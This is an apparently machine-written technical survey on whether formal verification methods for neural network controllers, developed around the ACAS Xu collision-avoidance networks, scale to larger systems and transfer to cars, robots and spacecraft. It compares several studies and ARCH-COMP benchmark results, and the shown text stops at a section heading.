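# Whether verification methods for autonomous systems scale and transfer beyond aviation

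## Verifying a controller, and what it means for a method to scale or transfer

A neural network controller is a trained network that maps measurements of a physical system to control commands, such as how hard to brake or which way to turn. Formally verifying one means proving, usually with a computer's help, that it meets an exactly stated requirement in every situation within a defined range. Testing covers only the situations that somebody tried. Much of the research on such proofs developed around a single test case, ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose large rule table engineers compressed into neural networks. Researchers whose methods succeed on ACAS Xu often say that the methods will also work for cars, robots and other autonomous machines. That claim is hard to judge because "scalable" has at least five meanings in this field and "transfer" has three.

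### The control loop

When a car automatically follows another on a motorway, a sensor measures the gap and the two speeds, and a controller turns those measurements into an acceleration command. The plant, meaning the physical system as its equations of motion describe it, responds to the command, the gap changes, and the sensor measures again. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021), which presents a tool for analysing such control loops, describes a controller that reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command constant until the next reading, while the plant moves continuously.

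A proof about this loop needs a specification, an initial set and a time horizon. The specification is the exact statement to be proved, such as "the gap never falls below the safe distance". The initial set is the range of starting states for which the proof must hold, such as every gap between 90 and 110 metres at every speed between 28 and 32 metres per second. It can also represent measurement error. If a car's position is measured only to within a metre, the set can include every position the car might be in. The time horizon is the length of time that the proof covers. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) combines these in one standard task, which is to prove that from every state in the initial set, the system will be inside a target region at the end of the horizon without having touched an unsafe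 region on the way.

Open-loop verification proves a property of the network's outputs for a set of inputs, without including the plant. For example, it might prove that the command is always "brake" when the gap is below 20 metres and shrinking. Closed-loop verification proves a property of the controller and the plant interacting over time. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) points out that open-loop specifications constrain the network's outputs, while closed-loop specifications constrain the plant's states.

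Proving that a network's outputs obey a rule (an open-loop property) does not prove that the system it controls is safe (a closed-loop property). A network can command braking whenever the rule requires it and the car can still crash, because the rule's 20-metre threshold was too late at that speed, or because the network brakes at one reading and releases the brakes at the next. Most earlier work on the ACAS Xu networks, the field's favourite example, had checked open-loop properties. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the whole loop and found near-collisions even assuming perfect sensors and an aircraft that obeys instantly. In one, the system turned an aircraft that was already clear back into the other's path. A closed loop can also be safe although its network breaks an output rule, if the network only breaks the rule in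 states that the system never enters.

### Reachable sets and how they swell

Most closed-loop tools work with the reachable set, which contains every state the system can reach from the initial set within the time horizon. If the reachable set and the unsafe region do not overlap, the system is safe. Nobody can compute the exact reachable set for most systems of interest, so the tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true one and is usually larger. If this larger set does not overlap the unsafe region, the system is proven safe. If it does, the system may still be safe, because the overlap may contain only states the system cannot reach. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, label that outcome "inconclusive" and warn against reading it as "unsafe".

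A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a yes or a no. A verifier that answers "don't know" to everything is sound but useless. In practice, a sound tool becomes less useful as it adds more surplus.

Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane. At each step the controller commands a correction of half that distance, so the next value is x' = x − 0.5x = 0.5x. If x starts anywhere between 0 and 1, its true range halves at every step. Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to compute with ranges, treats the two x's in x − 0.5x as independent. It subtracts the largest correction, 0.5, from the smallest position, 0, and the smallest correction, 0, from the largest position, 1. The result is [−0.5, 1], which is wider than the starting range.

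| Step | True range | Interval arithmetic | True width | Computed width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | [0, 0.5] | [−0.5, 1] | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | [0, 0.25] | [−1, 1.25] | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | [0, 0.125] | [−1.625, 1.75] | 0.125 | 3.375 |
| 10 | [0, 0.001] | [−28.8, 28.8] | about 0.001 | about 58 |

The computed width grows by a factor of 1.5 per step. The bounds remain sound, but after ten steps they are too wide to be useful. By then the vehicle has settled to within a thousandth of a unit of the lane centre, yet the bounds allow it to be 28 units away on either side. This happens because interval arithmetic ignores that the correction depends on the vehicle's position, so it allows a vehicle at 0 to receive the correction meant for a vehicle at 1.

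Jafarpour and colleagues give a two-variable example in which the same omission has an even worse effect. Their plant is stable on its own, and the controller only makes it settle faster. They look for a box around the resting point that the system can never leave. An analysis that uses only the range of the controller's outputs finds no such box of any size, because at each edge it has to allow for the command that belongs to the opposite edge. That command pushes outward with strength 3, while the plant pulls back with strength 2. Once the analysis includes the formula that links command to state, it verifies any box whose two half-widths have a ratio between 1/2 and 5/2.

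The remedy is to carry a formula as well as a range from step to step. In the lane example, the formula is 0.5x and the problem disappears. For a real network, Huang and colleagues use a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error, and they pass this pair through the network layer by layer and then through the equations of motion. *ReachNN* (2019), an earlier tool, uses polynomials for the same reason. Jafarpour and colleagues judge that methods of this type often need a lot of computation and generally do not scale well to large systems. The error interval can also grow so large that the method becomes no better than plain interval arithmetic.

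### Two hardness results

Over-approximation would be unnecessary if exact answers were cheap. Two theorems rule that out in general.

One result is about the network alone. A ReLU, a common building block in these networks, passes its input on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues claimed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Verifying here means deciding whether some input in a given region produces an output in another given region, such as an unsafe one. NP-completeness means that every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, but no known algorithm finds the answer quickly in every case, and one that did would also quickly solve many other famously hard problems. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange agreed with the claim but found holes in its proof. Katz and colleagues had used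 the offending input itself as the short proof, without showing that it could be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead record whether each ReLU passes its input on or outputs zero. Fixing these choices makes the network linear, so the proof can be checked by solving a linear program, which takes polynomial time. They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

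The repaired proof shows that the difficulty lies in the number of ReLUs that could still be either on or off. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, hence 2^300 or about 10^90 on-off patterns, but Reluplex could prove properties of those networks because it did not have to try the patterns one by one. Over a limited set of inputs, many ReLUs stay on or stay off, and a verifier that can establish this doesn't need to consider both cases. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that Reluplex, the algorithm it extends, often doesn't need to split a ReLU into its two cases and is efficient in practice. Branch and bound, the approach behind today's strongest verifiers, builds on this. It first computes bounds that are quick to obtain, then splits the problem into smaller ones only where the bounds don't settle the answer.

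The theoretical limits are stricter for the loop as a whole. Computer scientists model systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching as hybrid automata. An example is a water tank whose level rises or falls at different rates depending on the position of a valve. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) examines which classes of these automata allow an algorithm to determine, for every automaton in the class, whether it ever reaches a given state. This is possible for automata with ordinary clocks, but adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, makes the problem undecidable. Such an automaton can simulate a general-purpose computer, so solving the problem would require determining whether an arbitrary program ever halts. Huang and colleagues note that the problem is also undecidable for plants under neural network control.

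Neither theorem predicts how a particular verification run will go. NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of each size, and a network trained to keep a car in its lane may not resemble them. Undecidability rules out a program that always gives a correct yes or no, but a verifier that covers 50 control steps, computes over-approximations and may answer "unknown" is attempting something easier. However, no general result guarantees that the next problem will be as easy as the last. A good run time on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about another, and the only way to find out how a verifier performs on a new problem is to run it.

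### What has to grow

Akinwande and colleagues call scalability "the central obstacle" to closed-loop verification, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists it among the current challenges. The term means little, though, unless we specify what is growing.

Scaling may mean handling more neurons. The time needed for exact analysis can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Bound propagation, which pushes upper and lower limits through the network layer by layer, needs far less computation. Jafarpour and colleagues report that, for one well-known version, the computation is proportional to k²M³ for k layers of M neurons, so doubling the width multiplies the work by eight and doubling the depth multiplies it by four. How many neurons a method can handle also depends on whether the plant is included. In Tran and Xiang's survey, the controllers that had passed closed-loop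 checks for emergency braking and cruise control had 50 to 200 neurons. By then, researchers were already applying related methods to image classifiers with tens of millions of parameters, but without a plant.

Adding state variables causes a different problem. One way to limit the swelling in the lane example is to split the initial range into pieces and follow each separately. Keeping every piece narrower than 0.1 after ten steps takes 577 pieces. With six variables that behave this way, the grid has 577^6 boxes, or about 4 × 10^16. Methods that avoid splitting can handle many more variables. Jafarpour and colleagues follow only an upper and a lower bound for each variable, which amounts to simulating one trajectory of a system twice the size, and they report results for a platoon of vehicles with up to 200 state variables. The resulting boxes are loose, but they reduce the looseness by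 including some of the interaction between controller and plant.

A longer horizon gives errors more steps over which to compound. An error that grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step is about 58 times larger after ten steps. A larger initial set makes verification harder for exact methods because more ReLUs can switch within it, and for over-approximating methods because the surplus grows with the set. Tran and Xiang observe that several methods advertised as scalable worked only on small input sets. Each additional vehicle adds its own state variables and often its own copy of the network, and the number of pairs that must not collide rises from 10 for five vehicles to 190 for twenty.

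A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Bak and Tran round the state of the system to a grid before it enters the network, so verification only requires running the network on each grid point. The size and architecture of the network then hardly matter, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and they say the strategy works only when there are few inputs.

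### What has to carry over

Tool transfer means that the same software runs on a different system. For example, a program that verified an aircraft model might then verify a cruise-control model after the user supplies new equations and a new network. The evidence for it is a record of runs on several systems, including failures. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write that many earlier approaches rely on special assumptions about the system or the proof and are difficult to move to new settings. They say that switching their general-purpose verifier from one type of property to another usually requires changing a few lines of code. That claim is about how much code the user has to change, and only runs can show whether the verifier then finishes with an answer.

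In method transfer, the procedure carries over but requires new modelling or code. Bak and Tran's procedure works backwards from collision states to check whether any legitimate starting state leads to one, and one could apply it to ships after modelling how ships turn. To show that the method transfers, someone has to carry out the second case and report how much of the first had to be rebuilt. Bak and Tran call their technique general, but they evaluate it only on aircraft collision avoidance.

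Guarantee transfer, the most valuable and rarest kind of transfer, means that a result proved for one system or model holds for another without a new proof. For example, a proof about a simplified car model might also cover the car on the road. A method's success on a second system is no evidence of guarantee transfer, which requires a theorem that bounds the difference between the two systems. Even small differences matter. Bak and Tran state that a proof for their rounded system does not cover the original network, which differs only in the rounding.

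Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a theorem in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*. They start with a certificate, a function of the state whose properties imply safety with no time limit, for a point mass whose acceleration can be commanded directly. They want to use it to protect a quadrotor, which has to tilt before it can move sideways. To link the two systems, they use a second function that measures the mismatch between them. This function must bound the distance between their positions, and it must shrink over time under some rule that translates the quadrotor's commands into commands for the point mass. They then tighten the safe region by a margin that grows with the mismatch, and prove that the quadrotor can stay inside the tightened region. Finding the mismatch function takes substantial work for each new pair of systems.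 One step in the proof as written is also not fully justified. It uses the certificate's inequality for every command to the point mass, but the definition guarantees the inequality only for some command in each state. Anyone relying on the theorem should therefore check that the translated command satisfies it.

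## The collision-avoidance study that claimed wide applicability

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, a family of systems meant to replace the collision-avoidance equipment now on airliners. It tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and once a second gives its own aircraft, the ownship, one of five advisories. These are "clear of conflict", which means no manoeuvre is needed, weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second. The system should prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

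The designers of ACAS Xu had a computer calculate a score for every advisory in every situation, rather than writing the rules by hand. They described an encounter as a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes and weighed avoiding collisions against avoiding needless alerts. *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the first tables took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers then removed entries in regions where the scores hardly varied, reducing the tables to about 2 gigabytes. A table of that size holds about 600 million numbers, five scores for each of 120 million situations. Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

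Two gigabytes may still be too much for certified avionics hardware, so engineers trained 45 neural networks to approximate the table in about 5 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to lost vertical separation. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. When both aircraft fly at the same altitude, it uses only five of the networks. The last advisory determines which network runs next, so any analysis of the closed loop has to track the advisories as well as the aircraft.

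### Two tools in one loop

In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues set out to verify this loop by combining two existing tools. They presented the work at the 2024 SciTech Forum of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, according to their code page, which Ecosyste.ms indexes. One tool, nnenum, computes the possible outputs of a ReLU network for a given set of inputs, but it has no model of an aircraft. The other, Verse, is a Python library that computes reachable sets for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions, but it had no built-in way to verify decisions made by a neural network.

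The combined analysis repeats four steps.

1. It takes a set of possible ownship states and a state for the intruder, and converts them into the distance and angles that the networks expect.
2. nnenum pushes this set through the network layer by layer. It begins with quick over-approximations. If they don't settle the question, it splits the set at ReLUs that could be either on or off and follows both parts. The result is a list of at most five advisories.
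3. For each advisory on the list, Verse moves the aircraft forward by one second. The ownship flies in a plane at constant speed v, and the advisory changes its heading θ by an angle u, so x' = x + v cos θ, y' = y + v sin θ and θ' = θ + u. The region that the possible flights sweep out is a reach tube.
4. The program checks the tube for safety, puts each new set and its advisory in a queue, and goes back to the first step until the time horizon ends.

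If the network would order a weak right turn from the left end of the starting set and no turn from the right end, the list has two entries and the analysis must follow two branches from then on. If all five advisories were possible at every step, 96 seconds would produce 5^96 branches, or about 10^67. Real encounters branch far less. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, who had also used nnenum on this system, observed that every split leaves smaller sets, which are less likely to need splitting later. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, limited the branching directly. Whenever their analysis held more than five sets, it merged the closest two that shared an advisory. This keeps the work proportional to the number of steps but makes the sets looser. Puthumanaillam and colleagues describe no merging and do not report how many branches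 they followed.

The loop covers every possible flight only if the list in step 2 contains every advisory that the network might issue. The paper calls the entries "verified" decisions and describes them as a subset of the network's decisions, but doesn't state what property a decision must satisfy to stay on the list. If nnenum removes only advisories that the network cannot issue, this excludes no possible flights. If it removes advisories for failing some other test, the tubes leave out flights that the real network would command.

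Step 3 gives a weaker kind of guarantee. Verse simulates flights and learns from them a discrepancy function, which bounds how far apart two flights can drift if they start close together. The bound is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability it holds for all but a small fraction of flights. The combined analysis is therefore not strictly sound, although the chance that it wrongly reports "safe" may be small. Learning the bound makes sense when nobody has usable equations for the plant, but here the equations are simple. Bak and Tran rewrite the same constant-speed turn as a linear system, so a matrix multiplication computes exactly where a whole set of states moves.

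### Two encounters

The experiment consists of two encounters drawn from random seeds. In both, the intruder never manoeuvres. The ownship starts with a fixed heading and speed, and only its starting position varies, along a 2,000-foot line at right angles to its direction of flight.

In the first encounter, which lasts 96 seconds, the ownship flies at 148 feet per second and the intruder at 579. The listed positions and headings put the two on a collision course. If neither turned, an ownship starting from the middle of the line would pass within a few hundred feet of the intruder after about 76 seconds. The networks turn the ownship right. None of the reach tubes meets the intruder's path, and the study concludes that the advisories are safe in this scenario.

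The second encounter lasts 100 seconds, with the ownship flying at 690 feet per second and the intruder at 1,147. About half of the tubes cross the intruder's path. Puthumanaillam and colleagues interpret this as a potential for unsafe encounters, and note that the analysis also identifies starting positions from which the ownship stays clear.

Neither result quite shows whether a near mid-air collision would occur, because the authors report no separation distances. Two aircraft can come within 500 feet without their paths crossing, or cross paths harmlessly by reaching the crossing point at different times. The tubes are also over-approximations, so a crossing between them is inconclusive.

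The 100-second time horizon may also be too short in the second case. On the listed figures, if neither aircraft turned, the faster intruder would still be about 3,500 feet behind the ownship when the analysis stops, and the closest pass would come about seven seconds later. The turns change this geometry, but the analysis may still end before the closest pass.

The authors also say their analysis accounts for sensor noise. They model the noise in the intruder's measured position as Gaussian, with a mean and variance they chose arbitrarily and do not report. A Gaussian error has no upper limit, so no bounded region can contain every possible measurement. A proof would need to cut the error off at some limit, and they do not give one.

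### The claim and its support

The authors draw a broad conclusion from these two encounters. They describe their work as "a scalable and adaptable methodology that can extend to other autonomous systems", and give examples ranging from air traffic management to autonomous vehicles in cities.

The claim of wide applicability has some merit. Nothing in nnenum is specific to aircraft, since it accepts any feedforward network built from ReLUs. Verse is designed for scenarios with several agents, and users write each agent's decision rules in ordinary Python. It also sorts the paths on a map into a finite number of types, so the same decision rules work on any map with the same types, which would be useful on roads. Its method of learning bounds from simulations comes from DryVR, a tool for automotive systems. A competent user could quite plausibly model a car with these two tools and get some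 output.

That argument covers only the parts, but the paper claims wide applicability for the combination. Showing that the tool transfers would have required running the combined program on a second system, and the study ran it only on ACAS Xu, without trying another controller or plant. To show that the method transfers, the paper would have had to explain what needs rebuilding for a car, which it doesn't discuss. It also offers no theorem that would carry a guarantee from one system to another.

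The claim that the method is scalable has even less support. The authors tried no networks larger than those of ACAS Xu. Each aircraft has only three changing state variables, and the starting set is a line. The horizon of 96 to 100 control steps is the only demanding part of the experiment, yet the authors report no run time for it. They say the combination has a potential for real-time computation that earlier tools lack, but they list the efficiency needed for real-time verification as future work, along with richer models of the environment and of vehicle performance.

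The loop is easier to handle for ACAS Xu than it would be for most cars. ACAS Xu has only five advisories, so the program can list the possible ones and follow each separately. A network that steers a car usually outputs an angle, which can take any value in a range. nnenum can bound the angle, but the program can't follow every value separately. If the program passed on only the range, the bounds would widen as they did in the lane-keeping example, so the loop would need one of the remedies built in.

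### What it costs to cover more than two encounters

The authors say their work fills a gap because existing frameworks typically ignore how decisions affect the system's motion. But one of the two works they cite for this, by Clavière and colleagues, does model that motion. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had also already combined nnenum with a model of aircraft motion to analyse ten encounters. These earlier studies give some idea of how the work grows when the starting set is larger than a line.

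Manzanas Lopez and colleagues varied the ownship's position in two directions, by up to 5,000 feet either way in one and 200 feet in the other, and found all ten encounters safe. They ran the same encounters through a second tool, NNV, but varied the position by at most 100 feet either way. With the intruder chasing the ownship from behind, NNV ran out of memory when they varied both coordinates, so they varied only one.

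Clavière and colleagues tried to cover every direction from which an intruder could arrive. They fixed the speeds at 700 and 600 feet per second, started the intruder 8,000 feet away, and divided the circle of starting positions and headings into 198,764 boxes. For each box, they computed where the aircraft could be at every moment of the next 20 seconds, not just once per second. If the result was inconclusive, they split the box into eight, up to twice. After about 12 days, they had proved the system safe for 90.3 per cent of the starting states and left the rest undecided. Coverage was lowest, at around 75 per cent, when the intruder came from the front left or front right.

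Bak and Tran went furthest, using a backward search that let both speeds vary over the whole range for which engineers had trained the networks. They divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups and, for each group, identified the states one second earlier that could have led to it. They then ran the networks on rounded versions of those states to check whether they would have given the advisory required for that step toward the collision. Most chains of such steps soon end. Any chain that reaches back to a distance of 60,760 feet, where the system first becomes active, represents a collision that the rounded system fails to prevent. When such cases were replayed without the rounding, the original networks failed too. The search usually found a failure in less than a minute.

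| Study | Speeds | Starting states | Result | Reported computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puthumanaillam and colleagues | Fixed, two encounters | A 2,000-foot line | One encounter judged safe; about half the tubes cross the intruder's path in the other | None |
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | Fixed, ten encounters | A rectangle of positions | Safe in all ten | None |
| Clavière and colleagues | Fixed | All directions, from 8,000 feet | Proof for 90.3% of states | About 12 days |
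| Bak and Tran | Full range | All directions, from 60,760 feet | Collisions | Usually under a minute |
| Bak and Tran, rounded system | Ownship 1,000–1,200 ft/s, intruder full range | All directions, from 60,760 feet | Proof of safety | 32 minutes |

The last row shows how narrow the safe region was. With a very fast ownship, Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe after checking 3.7 million cases on a machine with 128 virtual processors. When they lowered the ownship's speed to between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision at 964.1.

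Bak and Tran also measured how easily simulation could miss such failures. In batches of 1.5 million random encounters, it found an average of 17 collisions at equal altitude. With changing altitude the average was 0.07, so most batches found none. In the simulated collisions at equal altitude, the intruder was typically very fast and the ownship slow, averaging 998 and 133 feet per second. The backward search also found collisions at far less extreme speeds, including one with an intruder at 390 feet per second. In that case, the advisory flipped from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing wrapped from −180 to 180 degrees. They suspect that this jump in the network's input caused the failure.

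A safe verdict on one encounter is very weak evidence that ACAS Xu as a whole is safe, and even weaker evidence that the method would cope with the full range of situations a car meets. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) judged full verification of the unrounded system "currently out of reach", even with an intruder that flies straight and sensors that make no errors. They proposed a series of eight benchmarks, starting with one uncertain quantity and ending with all of them, so that researchers could show how far their tools get. The analysis by Puthumanaillam and colleagues would fall near the start of this series.

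### A transfer that somebody carried out

Studies of this system often claim wide applicability. Clavière and colleagues call their approach generic. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, write that their methods and lessons can serve real collision-avoidance systems "or other neural network controllers". They did try their method on two systems, and the record of what changed between the two is more informative than their claim.

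VerticalCAS, which tells an aircraft to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS, which tells it to turn, are simplified stand-ins that the researchers built because parts of the ACAS X family were not public. They divided each system's space of situations into small cells and used Reluval, a neural network verifier, to find which advisories could occur anywhere in each cell. They then worked out which cells the aircraft could reach a second later, and repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. If that final set contains no collision, the proof holds for any length of time.

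The proof for VerticalCAS used 653,600 cells and took 5.5 processor-hours. It still held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the assumed value by 5 feet per second squared, but failed at 6.

HorizontalCAS needed 74.1 million cells and 227 processor-hours, although its networks were no larger and both speeds were fixed. This was partly because the system described the intruder by distance and bearing, which made the bounds on the next state too loose. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore trained networks that used x and y positions instead, and worked out new bounds for turning flight. The method transferred, but it needed new mathematics and a controller redesigned to suit the verifier. A carmaker with a finished network might not accept such a redesign.

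The proof also held only for aircraft that followed the assumed turn rates exactly. Julian and Kochenderfer then trained a more cautious set of networks that tolerated deviations of 0.2 degrees per second but issued alerts more often. When they allowed position errors of up to 5 per cent of the distance, Reluval took about a hundred times as long and the proof failed. Bak and Tran later analysed the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same fixed speeds in 60.6 seconds, which is at most about two processor-hours on their machine. That is a large improvement, but their proof holds only for the rounded system.

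Julian and Kochenderfer report that their method cannot guarantee safety when the intruder has as much control authority as the ownship, because the analysis must then allow for an intruder that chases the ownship until it hits it. Initial tests with equal speeds also failed, because the over-approximation let the intruder get closer than it really could. This limit applies directly to cars, since other vehicles in traffic are usually about as fast and agile as one's own. A safety proof for a car would therefore depend on an assumption about how other drivers behave.

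*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, made a more modest claim. It defined an advisory as acceptable if a strong climb or descent one step later could still prevent a collision. This definition turns a question about the closed loop into one about the network's outputs, which the verifier Reluplex can answer. Of 42,032 queries, 3,957 turned up an unacceptable advisory where an acceptable one existed. The researchers expect their properties to hold for other vertical collision-avoidance systems, and others can check this claim because the derivation uses only climb rates, accelerations and the size of the collision zone.

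Follow-up work from the Stanford group improved the analysis but still applied it to aircraft collision avoidance. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) objected that reachability analysis classifies a system as unsafe even if the dangerous states are extremely unlikely. They instead computed an upper bound on the probability of reaching a collision from each cell, given a model of how pilots and intruders behave. Verse uses probability differently, because its uncertainty lies in the bound itself. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* addresses the same kind of problem for smaller aircraft with less storage.

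Puthumanaillam and colleagues' published code example also uses ACAS Xu. It runs nnenum on one network and one open-loop property, then passes the results to a script written for ACAS Xu. A different aircraft model was already available, because in 2023 Sheikhi and Bak had released simulation code that connects the same 45 networks to an F-16 model with 16 state variables per aircraft instead of the simple planar model. Sheikhi and Bak had run their own experiments only on the planar model.

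## The same tools tried on twelve control problems

Puthumanaillam and colleagues ran their program only on ACAS Xu. Other verification programs get a broader test every year at ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition that is part of the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems. Developers run their own tools on a shared list of plants controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round, in which four tools attempted twelve problems on the same server. It is the best direct evidence of tool transfer so far, and it also lists the failures.

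### From cruise control to spacecraft docking

Two of the problems model cars. In the cruise-control problem, a car is 79 to 100 metres behind another when the leader suddenly brakes. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the follower covers in 1.4 seconds. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the follower's acceleration ten times a second. The "unicycle" problem describes a car by its position, heading and speed. A network with 500 neurons has to steer it from a starting square only 0.05 units wide into a small target region within ten seconds, despite a small error in its acceleration.

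A mobile robot has to drive past an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. Three problems involve aircraft: a quadrotor has to climb to a set altitude, an airplane has to keep its sideways drift and three orientation angles within bounds, and VerticalCAS has to keep two aircraft apart vertically. Two more resemble spaceflight. In one, a rotating body has to avoid certain combinations of orientation and spin, and in the other, a spacecraft has to slow down as it approaches another to dock. The other four are standard exercises in control engineering: a pendulum that has to balance upside down, a double pendulum, a pole on a moving cart ("cart-pole"), and a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight (TORA).

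The plants vary much more than the networks do. No network has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and all of them take the state variables directly as input, not camera images.

### How the tools carry a set around the loop

All four tools alternate between bounding the network's commands and moving the set of states forward, as the combination of nnenum and Verse does. They differ in how they describe the set and in how much information they keep about which command belongs to which state.

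CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes. A plain zonotope is a centre plus several line segments, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. In the lane-keeping example, the starting positions from 0 to 1 become 0.5 + 0.5a, where a is the factor. The correction is then −0.25 − 0.25a, and adding the two gives 0.25 + 0.25a. This is exactly the true range, from 0 to 0.5, because the position and the correction share the same a. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of the factors, so it can represent the curved sets that a nonlinear plant or network produces. Before CORA attempts a proof, it simulates random runs. If one breaks the specification, CORA confirms that run with rigorous bounds and stops.

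JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. Like POLAR's, these Taylor models each pair a polynomial with an error interval. CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, bounds the network's output above and below with linear functions of the state, then inserts these into a Taylor model of the plant. It can also split the initial set and process the pieces in parallel. immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, tracks an upper and a lower bound for each variable, as in the work by Jafarpour and colleagues, and has a newer method that tracks sets with slanted faces.

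*POLAR-Express*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, shows that two good tools can work poorly together if the connection between them loses too much information about the link between state and command. Its baseline joined α,β-CROWN, one of the strongest verifiers for networks alone, to Flow*, an established tool for plants, and passed only the range of possible commands from one to the other. In the main comparison, this pair proved none of the properties and disproved two. POLAR-Express, a faster successor to POLAR that carries Taylor models through the whole loop, settled all of them. On attitude control, the pair stopped without an answer after 583 seconds. CROWN-Reach builds on the same two tools but passes linear functions between them, and in the 2026 competition it proved a very similar problem in 3.2 seconds, though on a much larger machine.

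### Who solved what

The table gives the seconds each tool took to find a proof or, in entries marked "violated", to confirm a violation. "Open" means that the tool could do neither, and a dash means that its developers reported no result.

| Problem | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
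| Unicycle car | 4 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 412 | 135 | – | Open |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | – | Open |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Violated, 6.8 | Violated, 6.1 | – | Violated, 1.9 |
| VerticalCAS | 3 | 10 | Mixed, under 1 | Mixed, under 1 | – | Mixed, under 1 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | Contradictory | 7.2 |
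| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Open | – | – | Open |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | 4.1 | 0.6 | Violated, 0.03 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 20 | Open | 67 | – | 825 |
| Double pendulum, second controller | 4 | 20 | Violated, 5.6 | Violated, 1.2 | – | Violated, 0.4 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 227, smaller initial set | Open | – | – |
| TORA, stay within bounds | 4 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | – | 66 |
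| TORA, reach a target (two controllers) | 4 | 10 | 2.4 and 4.7 | 5.9 and 7.1 | 0.04 each | 0.1 each |

CORA proved or disproved at least one property on eleven of the twelve problems, and CROWN-Reach did so on ten. The same software handled a car, a mobile robot, a quadrotor and several pendulums, so these two tools transfer beyond aviation, at least for plants and networks of this size.

However, CORA's team tuned its parameters for every problem. JuliaReach's team varied its error tolerance from a billionth for the pendulums to 0.5 for docking, and chose by hand how to split the initial sets. This tuning may matter less than it seems, at least for CORA. When Akinwande and colleagues first ran CORA with one default setting on discrete-time versions of most of these problems, its verdicts were the same as with tuned settings, but the sets it computed were looser.

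The competition has also used the same twelve problems since 2024, so developers have had time to fit their tools to them. CORA took 215 seconds on the quadrotor in the 2024 report (Manzanas Lopez et al.) and takes 33 now. JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14 within a year, after its developers rewrote the underlying libraries. These gains are real, but the tools may not be as fast on a new problem.

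Running several tools on the same problem also exposes bugs, which can make a tool's results wrong even when its algorithm has been proved sound. Wang and colleagues found that the sets CORA computed for a quadrotor did not contain all the simulated flights, so a "safe" verdict could not have been trusted. CORA's developers confirmed a bug, and the published comparison uses the corrected version.

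The airplane has twelve state variables, but its row gives little evidence of how well proofs scale, because disproving a specification takes only one bad run. JuliaReach's developers started the airplane from the highest value of every variable, and it left the safe region within seven control steps.

### What made the hard problems hard

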